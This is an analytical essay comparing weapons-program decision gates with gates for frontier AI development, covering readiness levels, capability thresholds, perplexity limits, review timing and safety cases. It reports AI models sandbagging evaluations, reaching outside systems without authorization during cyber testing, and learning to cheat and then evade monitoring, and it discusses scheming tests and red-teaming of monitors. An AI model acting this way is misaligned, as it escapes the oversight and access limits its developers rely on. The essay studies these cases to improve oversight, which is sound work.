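Another mistake is to do arithmetic with the levels. They are ordinal numbers, so they rank technologies but don't measure the distance between them. A program with one technology at level 9 and another at level 3 has the same average as a program with two at level 6, but it has a much bigger problem. GAO has found that a single step can take several years, and that the steps get harder as a technology approaches maturity. A manager who has gone from level 3 to level 6 in three years can't assume that level 7 is a year away.

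GAO reviewed programs on the fast-track pathway, where 18 of 40 had started with immature technologies. For each program, it recorded the lowest current technology readiness level and the lowest level the program expected to reach. Using the lowest level avoids the averaging error and draws attention to the part most likely to cause a delay. But a program whose lowest level is 5 gets the same score whether it has one technology at that level or ten, so decision-makers still need the full list of technologies and their levels.

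### When the raters disagree

The Army's Maneuver Short Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) Increment 3 is meant to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are developing competing versions. The program office assessed every critical technology itself and found some less mature than the contractors had reported. According to the program, none is fully mature.

Officials told GAO they couldn't say definitively why the ratings differed, but said the contractors might be interpreting maturity less strictly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* pointed out that GAO didn't elaborate. The public therefore doesn't know how many technologies were involved or how far apart the ratings were.

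The competition may also have contributed. The Army plans to choose one of the two companies after an operational assessment in late fiscal 2027, and a company could lose by admitting that its technology is immature. GAO does not make this accusation, and honest engineers can disagree about what counts as a relevant environment. A second rating by people who aren't competing for the contract helps in either case.

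The stricter ratings also matter for the schedule. The program plans to start production in the second quarter of fiscal 2028 but expects its technologies to be fully mature by the fourth quarter. Even without delays, production could begin about six months before the technology is ready, a gap that an official who saw only the contractors' ratings might not have noticed.

### Thresholds for dangerous ability

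Readiness levels measure whether a technology works, while capability thresholds concern whether it could do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous ability it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

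In AI research, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, by 2024 standards. A model meets one test for Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

Developers measure some of these abilities in trials with human participants. In one design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. If 10 of 100 succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. OpenAI's threshold doesn't include a number, so someone still has to decide whether 20 points is "meaningful" help.

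A list of capability thresholds can also leave out dangerous abilities. OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that testers can measure it. In the 2025 version of its framework, the ability to undermine safeguards and the ability to act alone over long periods are "research categories", with no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI can still require extra protection when a model shows these abilities. But a gate that checks only the tracked abilities would miss one that is hard to measure, even though it could be dangerous.

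A missile contractor benefits from a high readiness rating, but an AI developer benefits from a low danger rating, because crossing a threshold brings expensive safeguards and delays. A cautious rater should therefore round down when rating a technology's readiness and round up when rating a model's dangerous abilities.

Unlike a missile seeker, a model can also make the rater's job harder by sandbagging, which means performing differently in a test than in real conditions. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else by using a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

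### Two scales for one gate

Lavin and colleagues adapted readiness levels to machine learning in a 2022 paper in *Nature Communications*. Their scale ran from 0, for basic research, to 9, for a deployed system that its operators keep monitoring, with a review at each level. A team could send a system back to an earlier level when it found a problem, which suits software well. But this scale, like NASA's, was mainly about whether a system would work reliably, so a model that was excellent at breaking into computers could have reached level 9.

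An AI gate therefore needs one scale for what the model could do and another for how well its developer has demonstrated the safeguards. Suppose that testers find that a new model can carry out complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. That would put it at High under OpenAI's framework, which then asks for different safeguards for different uses. OpenAI doesn't give its safeguards readiness levels, but a reviewer could do so like this:

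| Safeguard | What the team has shown | Level | Use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls against theft | The complete system has withstood attacks by hired testers | 8 | Developing the model |
| Containment and monitoring of a misaligned model | The full system has worked on this model in a trial with a small group of staff | 7 | Large-scale internal deployment |
| Filters against misuse | The filters have blocked attacks on an older, weaker model in a laboratory | 5 | External release |

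If the reviewer requires level 7 for every safeguard, the developer can keep working on the model and deploy it widely inside the company but must hold the external release. A reviewer who averaged the three levels would get 6.7, round it up to 7 and approve the release. To lift the hold, the team would have to install the filters in the actual product, on the new model, and have skilled attackers try to get past them. If testers had rated the model Critical, the framework would have required safeguards for development itself, regardless of the company's release plans.

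A safeguard's readiness level can also fall. A missile seeker should keep working as long as the missile, its targets and its surroundings stay the same, but a filter or monitor has to work on a model that the developer keeps improving. Last year's rating is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works on this year's model. After a large training run, a reviewer should probably treat the safeguards as tested only in a laboratory until someone tests them on the new model.

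### Perplexity as a shared limit

Capability thresholds are hard to share because each company writes and tests its own. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He reasoned that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data.

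To calculate perplexity, testers give a model text that it didn't see in training. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the testers note the probability, *p*, that the model had given to the token that actually came next. They then average the logarithms over all *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50 percent every time would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss.

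*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

Those levels may not be far off. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed set of data from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The new rate is a rough guide at best because it is based on less than a year of models.

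Pachocki's proposal has something like the two scales that an AI gate needs. Developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also expects current alignment checks to get worse as perplexity falls, and models to become more aware of being tested, so the safeguards could become less effective as the models improve.

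Eight days after the essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies jointly cap how capable superintelligence may become and raise the cap only once the necessary safeguards are in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power, which some earlier proposals used as the measure. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, so a limit on computing power gradually allows more capable models. A limit on perplexity would account for those improvements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment in which a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made roughly this point. The blog post supports the measure but questions whether it is enough on its own.

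Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict words equally well, with an average loss of 1.2 per word. If one developer uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses 1.6, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need to test on the same text. OpenAI can't easily share its private code, and a shared test is less useful once its text appears in training data.

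The more serious objection is that the measure covers only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, including the shift to models that reason at length before they answer, so a perplexity limit would have detected little of that progress.

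Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues against using it as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, Kaplan argues, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

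*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese-language post, includes some of Anthropic's figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

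A limit on perplexity alone might shift development towards reinforcement learning, the stage where the risk of models learning to cheat is greatest. If a company can't lower its loss any further, it can use the computing power for more practice tasks instead, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

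These are strong arguments against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Loss is available as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer could use a low loss to trigger closer testing and then base the limit on what the trained model can do. But neither perplexity nor a general capability index can identify a particular danger. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet.

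## When each gate should fall

An accurate measure of readiness or danger helps only if decision-makers get it in time to act. Once a contractor has spent the money, or a model has broken into another company's computers, reviewers can record the loss and limit what comes next, but they are too late to prevent the loss itself. Weapons programs have often created this problem through concurrency, which means starting a later stage, such as production, before finishing an earlier one, such as testing.

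Some overlap between testing and production makes sense. Operational testers need production-quality weapons to test, and waiting for every result may leave the factory idle and troops with old equipment. But concurrency is a bet that the remaining tests won't reveal many faults. If they do find a fault, the program has to correct the design and repair every unit already built. If a factory builds 152 aircraft a year and a fault costs $5 million per aircraft to repair, each year before testers find it adds $760 million to the bill.

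### The F-35

In March 2006 Michael Sullivan, GAO's director of acquisition and sourcing management, criticized the plan to test and produce the F-35 fighter at the same time. "We think that they should fly before they buy," he told a House subcommittee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first test aircraft flew that December, and the Pentagon began buying production jets in 2007, before most of the flight testing was done.

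Ten years later the engineers hadn't finished developmental testing. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) warned that delays from software problems could add more than $1 billion to the budgeted cost of completing development. Program officials thought they needed five more months, but they based this on the tests they expected to complete, not on the pace of earlier tests. A year later, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) reported that the department planned to leave some critical deficiencies unresolved until after the full-rate production decision, then due in October 2019, although department policy generally required fixing them first. Program officials replied that it was reasonable to resolve some of them during production.

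The F-35 program reached full-rate production only in March 2024, according to GAO, partly because of trouble with a simulator needed for the final tests. Meanwhile, the department kept buying up to 152 jets a year, Defense One (2022) reported. Reason quoted a GAO projection that the department would buy a third of all its F-35s before determining that the jet was ready for full-rate production.

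The gate stayed closed for more than four years after the planned date but did little to slow production, because the department could buy a very large number of jets as low-rate production. The 10 percent rule didn't prevent this, because it only requires an explanation to Congress. A production gate needs a firm cap on how much a program may buy before passing it.

The retrofits that followed are hard to price as a single figure because the same upgrades repair old shortcomings and add new abilities. In 2024 new jets went straight into storage to await a tested version of an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, a delay that Air & Space Forces Magazine blamed on concurrency. Deliveries stopped for about a year. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, then planned to begin delivering combat-capable jets with the upgrade in 2026, three years late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's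 *GAO: ‘Action Needed’ to Solve F-35 Block 4 Issues*. KERA News (September 2025) reported GAO's finding that the larger modernization package, Block 4, would arrive in 2031, five years late and $6 billion over its original estimate.

Concurrency can't explain all of this, since GAO also found supply problems. It also let the military spend years flying F-35s that a strict gate would have withheld, and GAO regards the jet's capabilities as crucial.

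### The Constellation frigate

The Navy hoped to avoid such trouble with the Constellation class by adapting an Italian frigate that was already at sea. In April 2020 it awarded Fincantieri Marinette Marine a contract for both the detailed design and the construction of the first ship. The gate between the two was a certification to Congress that the basic and functional design, which fixes the ship's structure and the routes of its pipes, cables and ducts, was complete. The Secretary of the Navy made that certification in August 2022, and construction began the same month.

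GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) found that the functional design was still incomplete more than a year later. The Navy had been scoring design documents as 50 to 75 percent complete because the shipbuilder had submitted them. It gave 50 percent credit even to some documents with no design content, which Navy engineers said the builder had submitted to meet a contract deadline. By February 2024 the Navy had approved only 168 of the 511 documents. Program officials defended the partial scores as more informative than a yes or no. GAO accepted that the certification satisfied the law, though the design fell short of what commercial shipbuilders require before they start building.

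The Navy therefore placed its gate sensibly but opened it too early. By September 2023 the builder had completed 3.6 percent of the lead ship instead of the planned 35.5 percent. The delivery date moved from April 2026 to 2029. The design also grew more than 10 percent heavier, and the Navy considered accepting a slower ship.

GAO reported in July 2026 that the Navy had obligated more than $3.4 billion to construct six frigates before completing the basic and functional design. A separate gate for each ship would have limited the money at risk. In 2024 GAO recommended that the Navy adopt a better measure of design quality and use it before starting the second frigate, and the Navy agreed. In September 2025 the program office still put the functional design at 87 percent complete, although officials said they had validated its maturity that May.

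The Navy calls its decision to cut the class to two ships a strategic shift, but GAO considers it a predictable outcome of a flawed acquisition strategy. In February 2026 the Navy replaced the fixed-price contract for those two ships, which had limited its share of any overrun, with one that generally reimburses the builder's allowable costs. In March it told the builder to stop ordering materials while it reviewed both ships for possible termination. The Pentagon can reopen a decision, as it did when it rescinded the Sentinel missile's Milestone B approval in 2024, but that doesn't recover money already spent.

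The Navy now plans a frigate called FF(X), based on a Coast Guard cutter, and officials say they will leave the cutter's hull unchanged. The Constellation class also started from a proven design. gCaptain notes that GAO has warned for more than a decade about overlapping ship design and construction.

### A release gate would have missed the Hugging Face incident

In AI, the most important commitment may be access rather than money. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems during internal testing of its hacking skills. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the incident in general terms. A gate at release would have come too late, and so would OpenAI's gate for internal deployment, because the company was still evaluating the model when the incident happened.

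Engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and didn't cover every run in which models used tools.

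OpenAI first halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. On August 7, the company determined that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its framework committed it to pausing development. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards and the models' behavior on smaller runs. The largest run was still on hold when OpenAI described these steps on August 18, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of the research on Astra was also paused.

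Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. It also reported that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI denied its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the attack. The pause had two possible causes, that incident and a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. If the threshold alone would have been enough, the pause is fairly good evidence that a gate during training can change a company's plans. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have applied the threshold as strictly in a summer without such an incident.

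The new monitoring rules work on a much shorter timescale. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to clear the most serious alerts, so a model could carry on for about an hour even if everyone kept to the schedule, which is a long time for an agent that works faster than a person.

Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute a task needs, so a team with a fixed number of chips would complete about 17 percent less work. Over a year, that equals losing about two months on the monitored work. A two-week pause once a year offers no protection during the other 50 weeks, though it takes less time.

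Anthropic had similar trouble. According to Fortune (2026), it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, which it disclosed in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 did things it had no permission to do in a cybersecurity test run by the UK government. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Since two companies were affected in the same summer, it would be rash to assume that internal testing is the safe part of development.

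### Before training, during it, before internal use or before release

A gate before training is the only one that comes before both the main spending and the existence of a model that could be stolen or misbehave. But at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, and forecasts are a weak substitute for knowing. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, Cotra already thought this was too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. That measurement was rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

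A gate before training is useful even though the model's abilities aren't yet known. The decider can still ask whether the sandbox would hold if the model turned out stronger than expected, whether the monitors cover every run, and at what points the run will stop for tests. If the team can't answer, it isn't ready to start. The uncertainty about the model's abilities is a good reason not to approve the whole project at this gate.

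Gates during training can use evidence from the actual model, but they are expensive. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If only one developer stops, it may also fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to keep its chips in use.

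Planning can reduce the cost. If a developer knows in advance that a run will stop after a certain amount of compute, it can schedule other work for the chips. It can also begin with a small run under heavy containment and expand only if the results are good, as OpenAI did in August. That partly solves the problem that a model may be dangerous to test but can't be shown to be safe without testing. Stopping points agreed beforehand should also be easier to respect than ones executives choose as a deadline approaches. OpenAI's later training guidelines move in this direction by calling for a safety case before a frontier run continues.

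The case for a gate before internal use has become stronger as models do more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, although the uncertainty interval was wide, at about 1.3 to 3 times. A model may therefore have its largest early effect through internal use, which can continue even if the company never releases it. But holding a model back from staff may also slow down the next one, which would hurt the company more than a few weeks of inconvenience. A gate that covers only everyday use by staff would have missed the Hugging Face incident, so the trigger should be the first time a model gets tools or network access, including during a test.

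By the time of release, testers have a finished model and a record of how it behaved inside the company, and outsiders can take part in the evaluation. Release is also the last chance to withhold the weights of an open model. These are good reasons to keep a gate at release, but that gate does nothing about theft, misbehavior in testing or use inside the company, all of which come earlier.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an independent supervisor the power to stop training runs above a stated amount of compute, releases of models above a stated capability level, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. These powers cover three of the four positions. But an agent could break out of its sandbox during a test without the supervisor's approval, so before the test begins, the supervisor would also need a say in how strong the sandbox must be.

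### The arithmetic of delay

Developers often object that any review lets the frontier move on while they wait. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how far. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that continues, the frontier grows over *t* months by a factor of

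2^(*t* / 3.6)

For a 30-day review, *t* is about 0.99, so the factor is 1.21. METR (2026) calculated a longer doubling time of 196 days for the period from 2019 to 2025. The table shows how much the choice of doubling time affects the factor.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.09 times | 1.05 times |
| 30 days | 1.21 times | 1.11 times |
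| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times | 13 times |

A 30-day review looks acceptable on either assumption. GAO once found that weapons programs needed about two years to prepare for a single milestone, which would be far too long for a frontier model. The product would be out of date, and so would the evidence about its safeguards, because attackers' methods and neighboring systems would have changed.

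The 1.21-fold growth applies to the frontier. The model under review stays as capable as it was unless its developer trains it further or gives it better tools. If a model with a 27-hour horizon waits 30 days, its horizon is still 27 hours, while the trend puts the frontier at about 33 hours. The frontier also moves in steps, so a given month may bring no new leading model or a large jump. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, whereas the trend implied about 1.6.

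A company's losses from a delay also depend on what the review stops. If the company delays a release by 30 days but keeps training and using its models internally, it loses revenue but hardly any technical progress. If it also has to stop training, it loses progress too. The formula describes the case where one company waits and the others don't, because if every leading developer stopped at once, the frontier would stop too.

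It is also unclear how well the horizons reflect real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for someone new to the job, such as a freelancer, rather than for a colleague who already knows the project. In METR's latest tests, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal company data. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew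 much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

If Naam is right, a company loses less useful ability to a review than the table suggests. Reviewers still have reason to be careful, because breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, and METR finds models strongest on tasks of that kind.

### Time to build and time to check

The growth rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are keeping up. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that developers publish two numbers for each new model generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a review it defined beforehand, covering what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They avoid the phrase "time to understand" because a review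 can end on schedule even though understanding may never be complete.

No natural rule requires checking a model to take less time than building it. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison as a warning sign and are more concerned about review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. Build and check times alone aren't enough to measure this debt. Suppose each model takes 120 days to build and 60 days to check. If the company has several projects under way and finishes a model every 45 days, it will produce about eight a year, while a single review team can check six. The backlog will grow by about two models a year even though each check takes half as long as each build. A developer should therefore also publish the interval between models and the number of unfinished reviews.

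The clocks don't stop anything by themselves, so each developer would also publish, in advance, a rule stating what it must complete before the next major step, such as certain evaluations, a review of serious incidents, and a decision on each known uncertainty. It could do this alone and immediately. Making the rule binding would take a contract with an outside supervisor and eventually a law, because a developer that bound itself alone might fall behind its competitors.

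Companies would have reasons to manipulate both numbers. They could start the building clock late, define the review narrowly, or declare it complete before the reviewers understood the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep the clocks, store the raw logs and publish every override. Until there is a supervisor, the developer would keep its own clocks and say so. The Navy also had a completion rule for the frigate, and satisfied it partly by counting documents that had little in them.

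A third interval, the time between the first sign of a problem and an adequate assessment of it, may matter more for incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording it, and in the Hugging Face case it was about two months. OpenAI's 30-minute limit wouldn't necessarily have shortened it, because the 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system raises an alert, and in May people saw the traffic without recognizing what it meant.

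## How much evidence a gate should require

Even a well-timed gate needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. The decider can ask the team to complete a checklist, keep its test results within set limits, or make a safety case. Suppose a developer wants to let a new coding agent work on the company's own source code. For a checklist, the team would have to confirm that it had tested the agent for attempts to escape its sandbox. The decider might instead set a limit of two escapes in 10,000 attempts. For a safety case, the team would have to explain why the agent won't do serious damage in this job, and the escape tests would be only part of that explanation.

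### Checklists

A completed checklist shows that people did the work. It takes little effort to use, a reviewer needs little expertise to read it, and it catches simple omissions, such as a monitor that nobody switched on. But a team can truthfully tick "tested for escapes" even if the agent escaped in every test, and the list covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. Milestone B now resembles a checklist, because the authority only has to consider each factor.

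A checklist can still help a reviewer check whether other evidence is sound. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that the nonprofit gave OpenAI when testing GPT-5 before release. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring results weren't misleading. An outside tester can't easily discover, for example, whether a company trained a model on tasks similar to those in the test, so it has to ask. The answers depend on the company's knowledge and honesty, so a gate that relies on them should make a named person responsible for them.

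### Limits on test results

A limit is stricter than a checklist because a model can fail it. Someone has to set the limit before the tests, since a team that has just counted 12 escapes will easily find reasons to tolerate 15. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommends that US defense and intelligence agencies that buy AI models fix acceptable failure rates in advance, along with the number of trials and the time and access that testers will get. The October memorandum draws on work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. In its sample wording, a model passes only if evaluators with a stated level of experience find no more than a set number of instances of a behavior, such as secretly leaking information, in a set number of hours and trials.

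The memorandum focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues goals that people didn't intend and hides its true goals or abilities. A scheming rate is hard to interpret without knowing the circumstances of the test. Pistillo and Stix might tolerate some scheming from a model that testers had given a bad goal and strongly pushed to pursue it, but none from a model that developed the goal by itself. A single limit on the combined results of both kinds of test could let a model pass despite unprompted scheming if it did well enough on the other tests.

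Numbers can also look more exact than the science behind them. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that nobody can yet identify a precise threshold for scheming, so they would use failure rates to pick out models clearly beyond what is tolerable. A result just inside the limit is weak evidence that a model is safe. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good alignment scores, outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the model to game the benchmarks.

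Sometimes the tests are too easy to set an upper bound on a model's abilities. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and thought a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information. A gate needs a rule for such cases, or reviewers may record the failure to find an upper bound as a finding that the model is below the gate's threshold.

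### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a claim about one use of a system and breaks it into claims narrow enough for evidence to support. British law has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it won't do serious damage while working on the company's code. The team could cite tests of the agent's behavior to argue that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, and attacks by skilled testers to argue that the sandbox and monitors would stop it if it tried. A reviewer can then challenge each step, for instance by asking whether the testers were as good at evading the monitors as the agent would be.

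Pistillo and Stix suggest a similar structure, in which the developer shows that a model is unlikely to be misaligned and unlikely to cause harm if it is. Suppose the team estimates a 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 10 percent chance that a misaligned agent would get past the controls. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.1 percent. But the second figure has to apply to an agent that has already fooled the alignment tests, and such an agent is probably good at fooling monitors too. If it would get past the controls half the time, the risk is 0.5 percent. Separate pass marks for the agent and the controls would hide this connection, but a reviewer can look for it in a safety case.

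The main weakness of safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion and look for support. A weak step can also go unnoticed in a long document, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. OpenAI's training guidelines require a dissent report, which is meant to counter this.

A team can also reach the right conclusion with a bad argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

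METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. A gate before release could not have used that evidence. A decider should therefore check whether the argument supports the conclusion, even when the conclusion seems likely to be true.

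A skilled writer can fit almost any result into a safety case if nobody has specified which results would count against its claim. For a serious decision, the gate should require a safety case that specifies those results in advance, and use a checklist only to confirm that the tests took place.

### Testing by engineers and testing by users

Whatever standard a gate uses, the evidence is only as good as the tests that produce it. In a weapons program, developmental testing by engineers and operational testing by typical users can produce different results. Engineers may confirm that a missile launcher is accurate, and soldiers may then find that they can't reload it in the dark with gloves on.

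In 1983 Congress created an independent test office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because many members doubted that the military services would report frankly on weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director answers directly to the Secretary of Defense. The services' own test agencies run the tests, but the director approves the plans for major programs and independently assesses the results. The law largely keeps the contractor's staff out of these tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat. The Pentagon cut the office's staff heavily in 2025.

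Before full-rate production, the director reports to the Secretary and the defense committees of Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if it can do its job, and suitable if it is reliable enough and troops can maintain, transport and operate it. For example, a missile that hits nine targets out of ten is unsuitable if half the missiles break during transport by truck.

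A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2008 that about half the weapons programs completing initial operational testing in recent years had not been rated both effective and suitable, mainly because of poor reliability. Since these weapons had already gone through developmental testing, operational testing was evidently exposing faults that the engineers had missed or left unresolved. The failure rate doesn't show what share of the failing programs were approved anyway, which would be a more useful measure of the gate itself.

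The law requires a report from the director before full-rate production, but the report doesn't have to be favorable. The director has no veto, and the Pentagon has responded to bad reports in different ways. In November 2000 the test office found the Marine Corps's V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, effective but not suitable. A V-22 crashed the next month, killing four Marines, and the Pentagon put off the production decision. It approved full-rate production in 2005, after another round of operational testing. The Pentagon moved much faster with the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft, approving full-rate production in January 2014 even though the test office had found that it wasn't effective at searching wide areas for submarines or at gathering intelligence. The Navy planned to improve the submarine search with later upgrades, so the approval may have been reasonable.

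### Realistic tests of AI models

Pistillo and Stix would use the same two stages for AI. Testers first look for scheming in a controlled environment, where the model can't do much harm. If the results are good enough, they repeat the tests in realistic conditions, where the model has real opportunities and incentives to misbehave. They start with dull, low-stakes work on unclassified information, such as automating documents, and gradually give the model more access.

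If a monitor flags something suspicious during the realistic stage, testers can stop the run and save its state. They can then resume from that point thousands of times in the controlled environment to predict what the model might have done next. Missile testers can't restart a flight partway through, so in this respect AI testers can get better evidence.

The memorandum also calls for tests of the controls around the model, and compares these controls to a second parachute. Human testers play the part of a misaligned model and try to get past the monitors and access restrictions. A good result counts only if there is evidence that the testers were at least as good at this as the model would be, and that the controls will work at least as well in real use as in the test. Both conditions get harder to meet as models improve.

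Pistillo and Stix also propose a consequence for failure, which the Pentagon's test office lacks. An agency would write acceptable failure rates into its prototype contract and refuse the follow-on production contract if the model exceeded them. This would work for a government buyer, but most frontier models reach the public without a customer that has that much leverage.
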